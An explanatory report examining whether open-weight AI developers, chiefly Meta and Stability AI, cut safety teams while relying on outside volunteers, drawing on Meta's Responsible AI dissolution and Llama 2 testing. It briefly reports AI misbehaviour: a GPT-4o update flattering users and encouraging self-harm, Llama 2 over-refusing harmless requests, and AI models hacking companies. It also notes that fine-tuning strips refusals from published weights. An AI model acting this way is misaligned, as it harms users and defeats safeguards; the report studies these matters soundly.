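# Did open-weight AI developers cut internal safety teams while relying on community oversight?

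## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have published such models, and OpenAI resumed doing so in August 2025. A closed model stays on the developer's computers, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's service.

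Companies that publish model weights often say that outside researchers and users help make the models safe. Some of these companies have also lost safety staff; most prominently, Meta dissolved its Responsible AI team in 2023. These two facts suggest, but do not establish, that developers saved money on safety because they expected volunteers to do the work. That motive is the hardest part of the claim to prove.

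### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. Many "open" releases include the weights but leave out the training data or the full code, so Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) prefer "open-weight" to "open-source" in *Beyond the Binary*.

The developer of a closed model can watch how people use it, change its filters or take it offline. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases to show what changes when a model's weights are published. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August,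 because every copy runs without OpenAI. People download that model more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. Anyone with a copy can switch off its filters or fine-tune the model (train it further on new data) until it stops refusing harmful requests. A hosting site can delist a model, which hinders casual misusers. Developers can also publish a corrected version, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they cannot guarantee that users will adopt it.

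The same access lets outsiders study a model in ways a closed service would not allow. Casper and colleagues point to independent safety research on DeepSeek's R1 model. Community oversight (testing, criticism and repair by people the developer does not employ) therefore does happen, and a company that praises it is not necessarily making excuses.

### What safety staff do, and how to count them

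Internal safety effort is the staff, money, computing time and testing that a developer itself puts into preventing harm. Some staff train the model to refuse dangerous requests, while red-teamers look for weaknesses by trying to make it misbehave. Risk reviewers check a product for privacy, legal and other problems before launch, and policy staff write the rules on what the model may do and when the company may release it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for the most advanced models, sets out a process in which developers identify risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, developers reduce them and repeat the process. Developers who sign the code complete this process at least once before a model reaches the market, and they must describe who is responsible for it.

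A single total for "safety staff" doesn't show changes among these jobs. A company might disband a group that studies fairness and hire the same number of red-teamers to test whether its models help with biological weapons. It would then be accurate to report both that the company had cut a safety team and that its total safety staffing had not changed.

Even within one kind of work, three measures can change separately: headcount, safety share (safety staff as a fraction of all staff working on AI), and independence (whether safety staff can object to a release without approval from the people who want to ship it). The company in this table is invented.

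| Invented company | Safety staff | All AI staff | Safety share | Who settles a dispute over a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 300 | 10% | The chief executive |
| After growth | 30 | 900 | about 3% | The chief executive |
| After a reorganisation, with no growth | 30 | 300 | 10% | The product manager |

Nobody in this company lost a job as it grew, but it would now need 90 safety staff to keep them at the same share of its workforce. Whether safety effort fell depends on what the 600 newcomers do. If they triple the number of models the company produces, each model gets a third of the safety attention it used to get. If they all work on one large model, the loss may be smaller. A falling share is a reason to look at the workload, but it does not by itself show neglect.

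In the reorganised company, both numbers stay the same, but the safety staff now report to a manager with a launch date to meet. Research on such moves doesn't clearly show that they are a loss, though this one looks like one. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies and found that they generally lacked authority over products and had to persuade product teams to cooperate. One of them had belonged to a team that owned no product and had to look for products to work on. A separate team can be independent and still have little influence. Practitioners interviewed for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020) listed roles embedded in product groups among the arrangements that helped them. To judge any such move, we therefore need to know who wins when safety staff and product managers disagree.

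Staff numbers also leave out computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes how safety research at a leading developer competes for chips with paying customers and with the building of stronger models. Thirty researchers with half their former computing time will run fewer experiments. Published staff percentages also don't always count safety staff. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that expected 5–10% of employees would have to work on security, which includes protecting the weights from theft and is a different job from making a model safe.

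### Three tests

For any given company, the claim is true only if all of the following are:

1. Internal safety effort fell.
2. Around the same time, the developer pointed to outsiders as a source of safety.
3. The reliance on outsiders caused the fall. Had the company not expected outsiders to do the work, it would have kept the staff.

The third statement describes substitution, which is the main part of the accusation. Budgets, organisation charts and staff counts are evidence of whether effort fell. Public statements show whether a developer pointed to outsiders, but they need careful reading because it can do so in two ways. It can praise volunteers who test its models, or it can say that whoever builds a product on a model must supply the safeguards. The second view, deployer responsibility, assigns a duty to other businesses and need not involve any community.

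A developer can also ask others to add safeguards while doing more safety work itself. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that some developers and enterprises will have to add safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's products. But before the release, OpenAI's staff fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, to find out how dangerous it could become in biology and hacking. Someone who read only the warning could easily have concluded that OpenAI was cutting back its own safety work.

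A company can also meet the first two conditions and fail the third. Suppose the invented company, again with 300 people, loses a large customer and dismisses a fifth of every department, including six of its 30 safety staff. Two months later it publishes a model's weights and a blog post thanking the outside researchers who will help make the model safe. Safety effort fell and the company praised outsiders, but the six would have lost their jobs even if the model had stayed closed. Safety staff still make up 10% of the company, or 24 people out of 240.

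Direct evidence would be a budget document or a manager's testimony citing outside help as the reason for a cut. Such evidence seldom becomes public, so most of the available evidence is indirect. It is more likely that a company replaced internal safety work with outside help if it dropped the tasks that outsiders had taken up, if it planned the outside testing before the cut, and if similar companies with closed models made no such cut.

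### Can outside help replace paid staff?

Economists have worked this question out most fully for bug bounties, in which software companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models a vendor that decides when to release a program and how much to pay for reports. Waiting leaves fewer flaws in the program but loses sales. After release, friendly and malicious hackers race to find each serious flaw that remains. A bounty makes the friendly hackers search harder, so malicious hackers are less often the first to find a flaw, and each remaining flaw costs the vendor less on average. Further testing before release is then worth less, so the vendor in the model releases earlier and outside work replaces some in-house work.

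Gal-Or and colleagues nevertheless advise companies to treat bounties as a complement to strong internal testing. They also doubt that the early-release result applies to vendors that cannot check reports and deliver fixes quickly. Checking takes staff, and Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, add its cost to the model. In simplified notation, the vendor's expected cost from serious flaws is

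C = K × (m·A·D + n·R·b) + β·n·e

K is the probability that a serious flaw remains at release. Each of m attackers has a chance A of finding it first and doing damage D, and each of n outside researchers has a chance R of finding it first and earning a bounty b. The last term is the cost of sorting through reports, where e is the effort each researcher puts in and β is the processing burden that each unit of effort creates. More outside searching reduces the damage but adds to the backlog of reports.

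Oyama and colleagues then shrank the pool of researchers from about 26 to about 9. With β at zero, the vendor's cost rose from 13.10 to 14.28. With β at 0.2, it rose only from 14.95 to 15.01. When the burden was high enough, the vendor was better off with fewer helpers. AI-written reports have made this burden a practical problem. The bounty platform Bugcrowd reported a 334% increase in its queue over three weeks, and curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of such reports.

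To replace an internal team, outsiders must also find what employees would have found. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) compared reports on two web browsers, Firefox and Chromium, the project behind Google Chrome. Chromium alone had 12,221 valid reports from outsiders and 13,137 from inside. The two groups found significantly different types of flaw, which suggests that without either group, some flaws would be missed. However, *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) does not settle whether ordinary internal work would have found the most valuable bugs in the programme it studied. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), a study of 35 programmes, found that outside researchers tended to move to newly launched programmes, whereas an employee can be told to keep testing an older product.

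In one respect, open weights strengthen the case for keeping safety staff. A bounty works because the vendor can fix what hackers find. But an open-weight developer can fix only its next release, so a flaw that outsiders discover after publication stays in the copies people already have. For this reason, Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a workshop in April 2024, suggests that open models should meet a higher standard in testing than closed ones. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, likewise argues that irreversible release makes everything a developer does beforehand more important.

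Outside reviewers can add to the staff's work before a release. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations on OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss. OpenAI adopted nine, explained why it rejected the others, and ran further experiments in response to METR and other reviewers.

Open-weight developers also differ from the vendor in these bug-bounty models in a way that favours cuts. The vendor pays for the damage that attackers do. An open-weight developer may bear little of the loss when a stranger misuses a copy or another company builds a bad product on it, and it then has less reason to test, with or without volunteers. Partnership on AI warns that when different parties train, adapt, host and deploy a model, it can happen that none of them takes responsibility. Such a developer could reduce its safety work without believing that anybody else was doing it.

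### Other reasons for a small safety team

General cost-cutting is the most obvious rival explanation. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* and found that more than 120 mention companies giving responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. They also describe severely understaffed teams and specialists with little job security, so safety jobs are at risk whenever money is short, whether or not the company releases its weights. Cuts of similar depth in unrelated departments would favour this explanation. A company that is replacing internal safety work with community oversight should protect its bounties, research grants and early access for testers, while one that is simply short of money will probably cut those as well. Deng and colleagues report cases where plans to involve outside experts failed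 because the internal team had too little time and money to recruit them.

If a company has moved its safety staff into product teams, the same people should be doing recognisably the same work there within weeks. This explanation is less likely if they left the company or if their new job descriptions include no safety duties.

Automation would leave different evidence. Some of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed wanted automated tools because these would let them cover more products without more staff. If automation explains a cut, the tools should have been in use before the jobs went, and the number of tests or reviews should have held steady afterwards, with no rise in missed problems. If volunteers built and maintain the tools, the case looks more like substitution.

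A change of strategy is harder to recognise, because companies describe almost any cut as one. The explanation is believable when the company also stopped the work those employees did, for example by dropping the product they reviewed, or when it is hiring in another branch of safety. If a developer stops publishing weights and cuts safety staff in the same months, it can hardly be relying on outsiders to examine its new models, because they don't have the weights.

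Some companies never had a safety team to cut. Startups find it harder than large technology companies to support this kind of work, according to Deng and colleagues, even when their staff recognise that it matters. The clearest case to check is Mistral, which released its first model in 2023 without any moderation mechanism. A company that starts with no safety staff fails the first test because it made no cuts, but it may rely on outsiders more than a company that made deep ones. The question then is why its founders did not hire safety staff. Their statements at the time of the first release and their early job advertisements would help to answer that, as would a comparison with closed-model startups of the same age and size. If those startups had no safety staff either, youth and lack of money explain the absence better than open weights do.

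## What developers have said about outside contributors and safety

Developers of open-weight models have described outsiders' role in safety in three ways. Some say outsiders add to the company's own testing. Some say whoever uses a model or builds on it is responsible for the safeguards. The third claim, that outsiders can do the work in place of employees, is by far the rarest, and it is the one that would support the charge that developers replaced safety staff with community oversight. The closest examples came in 2022 from Stability AI, the London startup behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. No open-weight developer appears to have cited community oversight as its reason for cutting safety staff.

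### Outsiders as an addition to the company's testing

In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that open models should be safer than closed ones because more people can examine them. He made the argument in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an open letter that accompanied the release of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. He also wrote that Meta tested and red-teamed its models before release, and that anyone else could test them too because they were open. He relied on governments and large institutions to counter deliberate misuse, since they would have similar models and more computing power than a lone attacker. Neither argument requires Meta to employ fewer safety staff, and the first depends on Meta employing some to test its models.

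A year later he was more cautious. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated 30 July 2025, he wrote that AI beyond human ability would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He did not mention outside testers. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took the letter as a sign that Meta might release less. If Zuckerberg had seen outsiders as the main protection, he would have had reason to let more people inspect models as they became more dangerous. Holding some models back leaves the safety work on them largely to Meta's own employees.

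On 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg returned to praising openness in Meta's letter *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that Meta would resume releasing some open models, and the company announced one, Muse Glimmer, the same day, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026). His general theory was that safety comes from a balance of power. In his view, one person with a superhuman hacking tool could break into almost anything, but if everyone had such a tool, defenders would use it to strengthen every system.

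He supported this with the record of open-source software, which he called more secure because more people can find flaws, fix them and upgrade easily. The point about upgrades applies poorly to published weights, because old copies stay in use. He also gave the recent example of Hugging Face, the hosting site, which had used openly available models to patch vulnerabilities during a security incident. In that case open models helped to repair other software, rather than volunteers repairing the models.

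In another passage, Zuckerberg reasoned that people will not trust an AI agent (a system that acts on their behalf) with sensitive tasks if it works against them. He concluded that if billions of people are "using and scrutinizing" such agents, developers must have solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. This only follows if users notice when an agent fails them, and they could easily miss rare or gradual failures. A user may also be content with an agent that harms someone else.

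Even if the argument were sound, mass adoption would show only that someone had done the alignment work. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would "focus heavily on alignment", but he defined alignment as helping each person achieve their own goals, within legal and safety limits. A company that defines alignment more narrowly may need fewer people to work on it, and could then spend less on safety without handing any of the work to volunteers.

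Other parts of the letter suggest more work inside the company. Zuckerberg wrote that developers should continue to reduce biological and chemical risks in their models. He also announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. He proposed adding more outside help to this work by giving the government unfinished versions of new models, so that government engineers could find and patch weaknesses in critical systems early.

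Critics were not reassured. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, asked why Meta thought anyone could control systems far more capable than people. AI models, including Meta's own, had recently hacked other companies on at least three occasions. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI matters but said it needs support from beyond corporate interests. His point applies to community oversight too, because outside testers need money and computing time.

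In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for new flaws in its open-weight models and praised the value of "thousands of independent minds". In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, Weedon (2025) welcomed the contest but wanted OpenAI to publish more about what it does with the findings. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether their reports change anything.

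### Responsibility passed to users and deployers

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022. Its announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, described a licence under which ethical and legal use of the model is "your responsibility". Anyone who distributed the model had to include the licence, and anyone who built a service on it had to show the licence to its users. The package included a safety classifier that filters out unwanted images, but users could adjust its settings. Stability AI also asked the community how to improve the classifier.

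Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder and then its chief executive, predicted that 99% of users would have good intentions, in an interview with the columnist Parmy Olson published in the Taipei Times (2022). Even if he was right, a million users would include 10,000 without good intentions. Critics later complained that the company's model had too few controls and that people had used it to make pornography and deepfakes. Mostaque replied that "a percentage of people are simply unpleasant and weird", according to Smith (2023), in *OpenAI’s actions 'fundamentally wrong', says Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque*.

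Casper, Christoffersen and Yew argued that Stability AI shared responsibility with users for the harm done with Stable Diffusion. They said the model made it almost effortless to create sexual images of a particular person for blackmail or harassment, and that the company's efforts to prevent misuse had foreseeably failed. They also held OpenAI partly responsible, whose closed image generator DALL-E 2 had inspired imitators, so their objection was not only to open release.

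Stability AI took back part of the job within about three months, filtering sexual images out of the training data for version 2.0 in November 2022. According to Fortune (2022), Mostaque told users on the chat service Discord that the company had to block either images of children or pornographic images, because allowing both was too dangerous. Many users objected. Mercury's *Emad Mostaque, unleashing AI* (2022) reported that a group called Unstable Diffusion was raising $25 million to train its own version on 75 million sexual images, though it too planned to exclude children. Stability AI soon released version 2.1 with a looser filter, explaining that the earlier filter had removed too many pictures of people and made them harder to generate.

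This group used the same access that lets volunteers repair a model to try to undo a safeguard, which complicates the idea of treating "the community" as a safety team. Mistral, too, looked to its users for help with guardrails when it released its first model in 2023.

More recently, AI developers have begun to give outside developers safety tools as well as responsibility for safety. In late October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight moderation model. Outside developers must write their own safety policy and give it to the model with the content to check. The model reasons through the policy and returns a classification, with an explanation if they want one. They can change the policy without retraining the model.

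Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025), published that November, welcomed this release as a first step. Its writers pointed out that OpenAI had opened the tool but not the policies and examples behind its own safety systems. Outside developers can therefore inspect how the model applies a rule they wrote, but they cannot compare that rule with OpenAI's or look for gaps in OpenAI's rules. When a few companies set the rules in private, the writers argued, everyone inherits their blind spots, and users cannot see, contest or repair the resulting failures. They called for:

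- safety tests that researchers and communities develop together;
- shared lists of risks;
- public registries of safeguards that the community has built;
- testing by a wider group than expert red-teamers.

Most of this is a demand for a say in the rules. It would probably create work for developers, who would have to prepare their policies for publication and answer criticism of them. The article calls for wider participation in addition to expert red-teaming, and does not suggest that companies could manage with fewer experts. Hugging Face has an interest in this, since its business depends on people sharing models. The article also does not specify who would pay for community testing or who would have to act on the results.

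### Outsiders in place of employees

Mostaque came closest to the third claim when he explained how Stability AI had judged Stable Diffusion ready for release. In the Taipei Times interview, he said he had relied on several thousand developers and supporters, who discussed on Discord when it would be safe to release. At most companies, employees make that judgement. Mostaque objected to leaving control of such models to "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto". Olson gave him some credit for the consultation but expected nobody to police the model's use after release.

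About two months after the release, Innovation Origins asked a Stability AI speaker whether the company had struggled to find funding. The speaker said investors could choose between a closed company of 500 people and a company of 100 people within an open community of 100,000. The comparison suggests that a community can make up for a smaller staff, though it was about funding and who would develop the technology better. The speaker also welcomed the groups already meeting to evaluate Stable Diffusion, but did not suggest that they took the place of a safety team.

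Stability AI had few employees to replace. TechnoLlama, a technology law blog, found 35 on LinkedIn around the time of the release. Mostaque later told Weights & Biases, a machine-learning company, that Stability AI had over a hundred people and that its role was to be "a catalyst in the community". By November 2022 it had 120, according to Mercury. Neither the Mercury profile nor the release announcement mentions a safety team. In the announcement, Stability AI credited Hugging Face's legal, ethics and technology teams, so another company's employees did some of the work. Stability AI did develop the safety classifier, so it did a small amount of safety work internally.

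That effort later grew. In a review of Stable Diffusion's first year, Stability AI reported that its team had grown fourfold, though that figure covers all staff. It then appointed Ella Irwin as its first senior vice president of integrity (*Introducing Our New SVP of Integrity, Ella Irwin*). Irwin had led trust and safety at the social network X, and her new job covered child safety, intellectual property and disinformation. Best of AI's *X's former head of trust and safety Ella Irwin joins Stability AI* (2024) dates the news to 9 January 2024, more than 16 months after the release of Stable Diffusion. In a later transparency report, Stability AI described an Integrity team that red-teams its models.

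This history includes no cuts to a safety team, but it is unclear why Stability AI waited so long to appoint a head of integrity. Lack of money doesn't fully explain the delay. The company raised $101 million in October 2022, and Mostaque told Mercury that its supercomputer cost $5 million a month. Confidence in the community may have made safety hiring seem less urgent. The company also launched more than twenty products in that first year and may have given them priority over safety hiring.

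### Meta's replacement of paid fact-checkers

Meta has announced that users would replace paid checkers, but for social media posts rather than AI models. In January 2025 it decided to end third-party fact-checking in the United States. "We're replacing fact-checkers with Community Notes," Zuckerberg said, according to Good Morning America. Community Notes, an idea Meta borrowed from X, lets users add context to posts. Meta also said it would stop scanning most new posts for violations and rely more on users to report harm, according to Platformer's *How Meta’s take on Community Notes misses the mark*.

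Zuckerberg named both the people who would lose the work and the system that would take it over. None of the AI developers' statements above does both. But the fact-checkers worked for outside organisations that Meta funded and were not Meta's own staff, so he was describing unpaid outsiders replacing paid ones.

Meta's motive is uncertain even here. Its executives cited free expression and reducing mistakes, and the company said that fact-checking had broadly failed to improve trust. Platformer also cites fear of retribution from Donald Trump. If that fear was decisive, Meta might have dropped the fact-checkers even without a replacement. An explicit announcement of replacement can therefore meet the second test without settling the third.

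A volunteer's note on Facebook appears with the post it corrects, but a volunteer who finds a flaw in published weights has no way to attach a warning to every copy.

### What public statements can show about budgets

A search of English-language letters, release posts and interviews from 2022 to August 2026 found no similar announcement by an open-weight developer about its AI safety staff. The search covered Meta and Stability AI most closely and excluded internal documents and Chinese-language statements by DeepSeek or Alibaba.

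The absence of such a statement is only weak evidence against substitution. A company that had replaced safety staff with volunteers would have little reason to advertise it, because customers and regulators might object. Meta did announce in January 2025 that it was replacing fact-checkers with Community Notes, but it could expect approval from people who disliked fact-checkers. A company that dismissed the people who test its AI models probably could not expect similar approval.

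Public letters also contain very little about resources. PPC Land, a marketing news site, counted eleven numbers in Zuckerberg's August 2026 letter. The only sum of money was a $50,000 bonus for teachers in one Louisiana parish. The letter has no figures for headcount or computing power, so readers can't tell how many people were working on alignment. It also omits capital spending, although Meta had just reported capital expenditures of $31.08 billion for a single quarter. Stability AI's report of fourfold growth is more informative, but the added staff may not include anyone who works on safety.

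Statements are more useful as evidence of what a company promised and whom it meant to hold responsible. Outsiders can ask, for instance, whether Meta's directors reviewed a particular release. The date of a statement matters too. Zuckerberg's July 2024 letter came eight months after Meta dissolved its Responsible AI team, so it is poor evidence of what managers were thinking at the time. Meta's October 2023 submission to the UK government is better evidence because it came only weeks before the decision.

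## Meta's Responsible AI team and its dissolution in 2023

Meta closed two teams with similar names about fourteen months apart. The Responsible Innovation team, which it disbanded in September 2022, helped designers foresee how a new product might hurt people. The Responsible AI team worked on the machine-learning systems inside Meta's products. Meta dispersed that team in November 2023, four months after publishing the weights of its Llama 2 language models and about four weeks after praising outside contributors in a submission to the British government. Reliance on people testing Llama cannot explain the first closure, which happened before Meta had released any Llama model.

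### The Responsible Innovation team

Margaret Stewart, a vice president at Facebook (now Meta) who helped found this team, compared it to a general practitioner in *Breadth & depth* (2021). Its members looked at a product early and as a whole, then referred the designers to specialists in privacy, safety or responsible AI. They came from fields such as anthropology, civil rights and ethics, and ran workshops where designers tried to predict misuse and long-term effects. Early in the pandemic, they wrote guidance for teams designing COVID-19 products, including on whether profiteers could exploit a tool. Closing the team removed this early advice, but other staff still reviewed products for privacy and safety before launch.

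The team had about two dozen members when it closed, according to *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022). Meta said that most of them would move to other roles but did not guarantee everyone a job. The team's leader, Zvika Krieger, had already left that year, and Meta gave no reason for the closure, according to Engadget's *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society'*.

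Meta most likely closed the Responsible Innovation team to save money. In July 2022 it reported its first fall in revenue since it became a public company, and Zuckerberg said that teams would shrink. By September its shares had fallen by more than half since the start of the year. Reliance on outsiders is also a poor explanation because closing the team probably meant that Meta heard from fewer of them. The team's staff had regularly brought outside experts and members of affected communities into their workshops.

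### What the Responsible AI team did

Accounts differ on whether the Responsible AI team began in 2019 or 2020. Kloumann and Tannen, both research managers at Facebook, wrote in *Building AI That Works Better for Everyone* (March 2021) that the company had created it "several years ago".

Facebook (2021) organised its responsible AI work under five headings: privacy and security, fairness and inclusion, robustness and safety, transparency and control, and accountability and governance. The Responsible AI team's best-developed work was on fairness. The team built Fairness Flow, a set of tools that helped engineers check certain models and their labels for statistical bias. It also developed a way to assess each product team's progress on fairness and set up a group of experts to advise on particular products. It was working with other teams on a standard format for documenting models and had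 begun to design an impact assessment for AI. Facebook also had an AI Red Team that attacked the company's content-moderation systems to find weaknesses, but did not describe it as part of the Responsible AI team.

Most of this work concerned AI that ranks posts, recommends content or recognises faces and voices. Calling the Responsible AI team Meta's "AI safety team" can therefore mislead, because the phrase now suggests people who stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon. Some of the team's expertise was useful for that job, but Meta could close the team and still have other people testing its language models.

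The team had limited authority and mostly had to rely on persuasion. In 2021 product teams inside Facebook's AI organisation were only starting to include its fairness framework in their goals, and the company said it would "eventually" require something similar everywhere.

### Shrinkage before the dispersal

In June 2022 Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, broke up the central AI organisation that included the Responsible AI team. In the announcement, Meta (2022) said that central teams had found it hard to integrate their work deeply into products, so the product groups would now own their AI systems. The groups that built AI for recommendations, advertising and augmented reality moved to the divisions that used it. The Responsible AI team moved to Social Impact, which, according to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, made tools to help nonprofits use Meta's social media platforms.

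It's hard to see how that brought the team closer to the systems it was meant to check, since the people who worked on recommendations and advertising had gone elsewhere. Bosworth had already made his case for decentralising about eight months before Meta released the first Llama model, and he applied it to every AI group in the organisation.

In October 2023 the news site Insider reported that the team had shrunk, and other outlets summarised its report. According to Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost, Responsible AI Team Shrinks*, the team started with 30 people in 2020, grew to nearly 40 and had since fallen to an estimated 25. The Daily Upside's *Meta Stamps Out its Responsible AI Team* cites the same report but says the headcount had halved. The two versions don't match, since a fall from 40 to 25 is about 38%, but both describe a large cut. IBTimes UK's *Meta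 Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* adds that layoffs earlier in 2023 had left "a shell of a team" with little control over its own actions.

Those layoffs were part of what Zuckerberg called Meta's "year of efficiency", in which the company dismissed more than 21,000 people. The published accounts don't show whether Responsible AI lost a larger fraction of its staff than other departments. If it did, cost-cutting alone would not explain its losses.

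The work also changed. One employee told Insider that the team's purpose had become making sure "we don't break any laws or get sued again". Jerome Pesenti, who ran Meta's AI organisation until mid-2022, said this shift towards legal compliance began that year under Esteban Arcaute, the team's technical engineering lead. Pesenti thought the change was reasonable but acknowledged that not everyone welcomed it. The team still published more than 20 system cards, which explain to the public how AI recommends content on Facebook and Instagram.

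Other technology companies made similar cuts. In March 2023, Fortune (2023) described AI ethics teams as among the first things technology companies had cut in the previous year's drive for efficiency. Microsoft, which keeps its leading models closed, laid off its ethics and society team that month. A Meta representative told Fortune that ethics remained a cornerstone of the company's AI research.

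### The testing of Llama 2

While the Responsible AI team was shrinking, Meta spent heavily on testing its new language models. It released Llama 2 in July 2023 with a technical paper. *Llama 2* (2023) describes the company's safety work in detail and reports that more than 350 people tried to make the models misbehave. These testers were employees, contractors and staff of outside vendors, and they included specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, law, civil rights and responsible AI.

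Testers worked in small groups, each focused on one kind of risk. They wrote conversations meant to draw out harmful answers, then rated how risky the answers were. The researchers used these conversations to train the next version of the model, and the testers attacked it again. Over several rounds, successful attacks on the seven-billion-parameter model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour, or from about one every 33 minutes to fewer than one every two hours.

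Meta's researchers also paid annotators to compare answers and choose the safest, and used those choices to train the models. In one experiment they used the same set of about 900,000 examples of helpful behaviour throughout and gradually raised the number of safety examples from zero to about 100,000. The models handled dangerous requests much better as the safety examples increased, and their average helpfulness score did not fall. But they refused more harmless questions that sounded alarming, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

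This work had gaps, such as red-teaming that targeted only answers in English. The 350 testers are also not comparable with a permanent team of 25, because some may have spent only a few hours on the project and nobody reported that the testers could delay the release. Still, Meta designed and paid for this large programme itself, and finished much of the work before the public could download the models.

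Meta also left deployers responsible for much of the safety work. Alongside its safety-trained chat models, it published base models without safety training. On a standard test of hateful language, the largest base model produced toxic text 24.6% of the time and its chat version 0.01%. Meta's researchers had deliberately left toxic material in the training data, partly because a model trained on hate speech can be better at detecting it. They wrote that anyone deploying a base model should add safety measures first.

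### The October 2023 submission

Before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the UK government asked several leading companies to set out their policies in nine areas. It published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) on 27 October. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, dates Meta's reply to 20 October, 29 days before news broke that Meta was dispersing its Responsible AI team.

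Meta (2023) wrote in its opening section that it continued "to invest in our Responsible AI Team", which it credited with work on privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency. That same month, Insider reported that the team had shrunk to about 25 people. The statement was not strictly false, since Meta was still funding the team, but it gave British officials little reason to suspect that the team had lost more than a third of its staff or would be gone within weeks. It is unclear whether the people who drafted the reply knew about the coming reorganisation.

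Later in the reply, in discussing vulnerabilities found after a model's release, Meta wrote that "thousands of open source contributors" were working to improve open AI systems, and that this helped it find and reduce potential risks more quickly. It listed four ways to report problems with Llama 2: a GitHub page, a form for risky output, a channel for security bugs and an email address for violations of the licence. It had also started a research community in which academics would study the privacy, safety and security of large language models.

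Meta described all this as an addition to its own testing. It said that feedback mattered "even with extensive pre-release testing", and elsewhere it pointed to "significant investments in red teaming" by employees, contractors and vendors. Meta's *Building Generative AI Features Responsibly* (September 2023) similarly said that the company was building safeguards into its consumer products before launch.

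Meta did, however, rely on outsiders to monitor misuse more than those assurances suggest. When Britain asked companies how they monitor for patterns of misuse once a model is in use, Meta's entire answer was "See response above", referring to its reporting channels and open-source contributors. That earlier response included a process for people at Meta to review complaints about the chatbots it ran itself. For copies of Llama 2 on other people's computers, Meta depended on someone choosing to report a problem, and a larger Responsible AI team would not have changed that.

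Meta also cited the DEF CON hacker convention, held in Las Vegas that August, where more than 2,500 people attacked language models from several companies. The event took place after Llama 2's release, too late to improve the copies already downloaded. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had closed models and used the same volunteers, so the event is weak evidence that publishing weights had led Meta to rely on volunteers.

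### The dispersal and the arguments about it

The Information, a technology news site, first reported the team's dissolution, and Meta confirmed it on 18 November 2023. Reuters (2023) reported that most members of the Responsible AI team would join the generative AI group and some would move to AI infrastructure. Meta said it wanted them closer to the development of core products and that they would keep working to prevent harm from AI. It also said the change would help it "scale to meet our future needs". According to Verdict, which summarised The Information's report, the move was part of a plan to put more resources into generative AI. Meta had formed the generative AI group only in February 2023, to develop generative AI products.

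The objection to this arrangement is that people who were supposed to find problems with a product now worked for the group that had to ship it. TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* collected the views of several analysts. Kashyap Kompella of the research firm RPA2AI thought it made sense to put ethics staff near engineers, because each group would come to understand the other's goals and constraints. But he told his own clients to also keep a separate layer of oversight for risk, legal and compliance questions. Alan Pelz-Sharpe of Deep Analysis expected "the rush to profit" to win unless governments policed AI companies strongly.

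The argument for embedding safety staff in product teams has some force here. The Responsible AI team reportedly had little control over its own actions, so its members had less independence to lose than the old organisation chart suggests. Bosworth's complaint that central teams struggled to influence the product also fits what ethics staff at several companies told Ahlawat and colleagues. A safety researcher inside the generative AI group might at least change how the next model was trained.

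However, Meta did not explain who would make the final decision if one of these researchers thought a model was not ready and the product manager disagreed. If it was the product manager, the move probably weakened whatever check the team had provided.

Some work, such as maintaining Fairness Flow and updating the system cards for Facebook and Instagram, had no obvious place in a generative AI group. Meta did not name anyone to take over these tasks in the statement that Reuters quoted. If the people who did them moved to chatbot work, that part of Meta's safety effort may have shrunk even though nobody lost a job in November.

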